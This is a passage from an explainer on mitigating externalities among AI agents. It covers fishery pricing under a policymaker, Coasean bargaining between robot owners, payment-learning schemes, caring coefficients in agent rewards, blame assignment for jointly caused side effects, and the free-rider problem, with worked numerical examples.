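The table compares the results with those under market-equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand. The last column measures how far stocks were below their natural level, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Policymaker's goal | Harvesters' revenue | Buyers' utility | Shortfall in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with equal weights | −7.4% | −7.0% | −15.3% |
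| Harvesters' revenue only | −1.7% | −24.7% | −2.6% |
| Buyers' utility only | −72.9% | +15.4% | −10.6% |
| State of the stocks only | −31.4% | +1.2% | −21.8% |

With equal weights, stocks were healthier, but the harvesters and the buyers each lost about 7%. The other rows show that the losses depend heavily on the weights, since prices set to serve only the buyers cut the harvesters' revenue by nearly three quarters. When the policymaker set prices, a separate program also divided the catch to maximise the buyers' total utility, which the market equilibrium does not do, and this may partly explain the buyers' figures.

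The policymaker did not need exact information. When it saw each buyer's valuations only as one of ten rough scores, the harvesters and buyers lost a further 2 to 5 percentage points, and the stocks did better than before. But these errors came from rough scoring, so the result does not show what would happen if buyers misreported on purpose to get a better price.

Danassis and colleagues also prove that market-equilibrium prices can make it optimal for even a sole owner to fish at full effort throughout, and they give an example in which this nearly empties the fishery in five months. But their proof requires buyers' spending to collapse. In the example, spending must be more than 47 times as high in the first month as in any later month, with further steep drops later. Milder conditions might also lead to depletion, but the proof does not establish this.

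### Bargaining over who gives way

Coase's alternative was to let the parties bargain. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for an efficient result. Property rights must be well defined, bargaining must cost little, and, in the textbook version, the parties must know their own and each other's payoffs. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) adds that the parties must maximise their utility and behave the same way whether or not they hold the right.

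Under these conditions, the outcome does not depend on who holds the right at the start. In the earlier example, moving robot A would cost its owner \$5 and save robot B's owner \$8. If A's owner holds the right, B's owner pays to have A moved. If B's owner holds it, A's owner would have to offer at least \$8 to stay, which is more than the \$5 it would cost to move. A moves in both cases, but which owner pays for the move depends on who holds the right.

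These conditions often fail in practice. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish farmers and waterworks, in which the waterworks could pay the farmers to pollute less. The theorem did not hold in this case, which the study attributed to unmet assumptions.

AI agents could make at least the bargaining cheap. Moving A makes the two owners only \$3 better off in total, which would not justify an hour of negotiation between people. If software could negotiate the move for a cent, the deal would be worthwhile, and so would many other small deals that nobody now bothers to make. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, hopes that research on incentives will support AI systems that can negotiate with people and commit to fair, transparent terms.

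Fast negotiators can still bluff. Suppose moving costs A's owner \$5 and B's owner loses \$8 if A doesn't move. If A's owner claims a cost of \$7 and B's owner claims a loss of only \$6, they won't reach a deal, although both could have gained from one. A version of the mechanism that Ng and colleagues describe removes the reason to lie. B's owner would pay A's true cost, \$5, and A's owner would receive B's true loss, \$8. But somebody else would have to provide the missing \$3.

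Easy bargaining also doesn't help people who don't know whom to bargain with, such as the diner who can't tell which reservation system took the last table. It could also create new harms. If people pay to have robots leave corridors, someone may send robots into corridors to collect the payment.

### Learning what to pay

Scheid and colleagues ask whether bargaining can work when the parties have to learn their payoffs from experience. In their main example, an upstream firm's production harms a downstream firm. Suppose the upstream firm earns \$50 a day and does \$40 of damage at full output, but earns \$42 and does \$24 of damage at reduced output. Reducing output costs the upstream firm \$8 a day and saves the downstream firm \$16.

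Without payments, the upstream firm learns that full output is best for itself, and the two firms together make \$8 a day less than they could. Scheid and colleagues prove that learning cannot remove such a loss if the upstream player's best action is not the best one for the pair. They then design a strategy that lets the downstream player learn what payments to offer the upstream player. Under mild conditions, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

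Helou extends this to cases where actions affect later conditions, as when pollution builds up. The harmed party first estimates the smallest payment that would get the agent to take each action in each state. If the agent accepts 8 but refuses 4, for example, the next offer might be 6. The harmed party has to repeat each offer for many rounds because the agent is still learning how to respond. In the second phase, the harmed party uses these estimates as prices and learns which actions are worth paying for.

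Helou's theorem states that the average welfare of the two parties approaches the best possible level. It assumes that the agent's average loss from responding poorly to offers shrinks to zero, which rules out an agent that keeps refusing 6 in order to get 8. It also assumes that every state comes up often enough for the harmed party to test its offers. This second assumption would fail on a lake where one mistake kills all the fish.

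Helou's simulation tested a fixed subsidy, not the two-phase method. An agent could reach its goal by a fast, polluting route or make a detour that reduced pollution. Subsidizing the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution, which shows that even a crude payment can help.

Both papers prove their results for one party that pays and one that is paid. If ten downstream firms shared the \$16 saving equally, each would gain \$1.60 from the reduction, and its share of the \$8 payment would be \$0.80. But each would do better if the other nine paid the whole \$8, so the payment might never be made.

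### Putting others into the objective

Designers can also build concern for others into an agent's objective, so that nobody has to pay or negotiate. In the method of Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, an agent receives its ordinary reward $r_1$, multiplied by $\alpha_1$, while it works. When it finishes in a state $s'$, it also receives

$$\gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V) \, V(s')$$

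Each function $V$ gives the future reward that somebody else could expect from that state, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that function, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly who will come after it. $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are *caring coefficients*, and $\alpha_2 = 0$ makes the agent selfish.

In a version for agents that act at the same time, the first agent receives a share of the other's reward at each step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where two agents each had to make a box in a factory. There was only one key to the factory, and the second agent followed a fixed rule that included returning the key. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results were:

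| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish first agent left with the key, so the second could never make its box. Returning the key left the first agent 1 point worse off and the second 90 points better off, so the first agent would return it if it gave the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first. This did not improve the total, because it only changed which of them had to wait.

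A little concern was therefore enough only because the harm was so large compared with the loss from avoiding it. When more agents are involved, concern for one can hurt another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it counts a later walker's trespass as a loss of 200 points. The fence forces that walker to take the longer path.

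Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose. They also leave open how to obtain realistic estimates of what others value. The method therefore requires knowledge that a robot among strangers may not have, as does the proposal to add a bystander's empowerment to an assistant's objective. The agent may also have an incentive never to finish its task, because harm to others lowers its reward only at the end.

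### Harm that no robot causes alone

Some harms occur only when several agents act together. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf may leave room for people to pass in a narrow corridor, but several together block it. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* offers a way to divide the penalty for such harm among robots whose tasks are otherwise independent.

Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty $R_N(s)$ for the state $s$ that results, and asks how far each robot could have lowered it by changing only something relevant to the harm, such as the size of its shelf. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$'s score is

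$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big)$$

where $R_N^*$ is the largest possible penalty and $s'$ ranges over the alternatives open to that robot. The monitor divides the penalty in proportion to these scores, and the robots plan again. Their tasks still come first, so they avoid harm only where they can do so without performing the task less well.

Suppose the joint penalty is 10, the maximum. Robot 1 could have lowered it to 2 with a smaller shelf, but robot 2 had no alternative. Their scores are 9 and 5, so robot 1 bears 6.4 of the penalty and robot 2 bears 3.6. Robot 2 therefore bears more than a third of a penalty it could not have reduced.

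The blame formula has an advantage over penalizing each agent for the harm that its absence would have prevented. If two robots each block a corridor completely, removing either one leaves it blocked, so that rule would penalize neither. The blame formula gives each robot half of the penalty.

In a test with two real robots, 40.3% of the states the robots encountered were harmful without any correction, compared with 10.3% with an extended version of the method. An adapted form of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward did worse than no correction, at 46.8%. The researchers who ran the test suggest that the adapted reward made each robot less cautious when there were few robots to share the penalty. Because they had changed the original formula, this result is weak evidence against the original method.

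The blame method requires a monitor that already has information on which joint states are harmful and how harmful they are, and robots that follow its instructions. A warehouse company can arrange both. On a public pavement, robots from several firms may have no common monitor, and a firm could refuse to accept its share of the blame.

### Rivals who do not pay

An agent that considers how its actions affect others can lose out to one that does not. In the grid world, the most considerate agent let the other use the key first because it had learned that the other would return it. If it met a selfish agent instead, it might never get the key back.

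Charges have the same problem when they apply to only some users. In the crowded resource, if user 1 pays the charge of 3 per unit and user 2 does not, user 1 takes 2 units and user 2 takes 5.

| | Total use | User 1 keeps | User 2 keeps | Total earnings before charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Only user 1 pays | 7 | 4 | 25 | 35 |
| Both pay | 6 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

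The resource produces more value than it would without a charge, but user 2 gets all of the benefit. Even if the operator refunded user 1's payment of 6, user 1 would have 10, compared with 16 when neither paid. A firm whose competitors are exempt therefore has good reason to oppose such a charge, even if it would welcome one that applied to everyone.

Whether everyone pays depends on whether those who do not pay can be denied access. A cloud operator can refuse to run a program whose owner has not paid, but curl's maintainers could not reliably keep out even someone they had banned.
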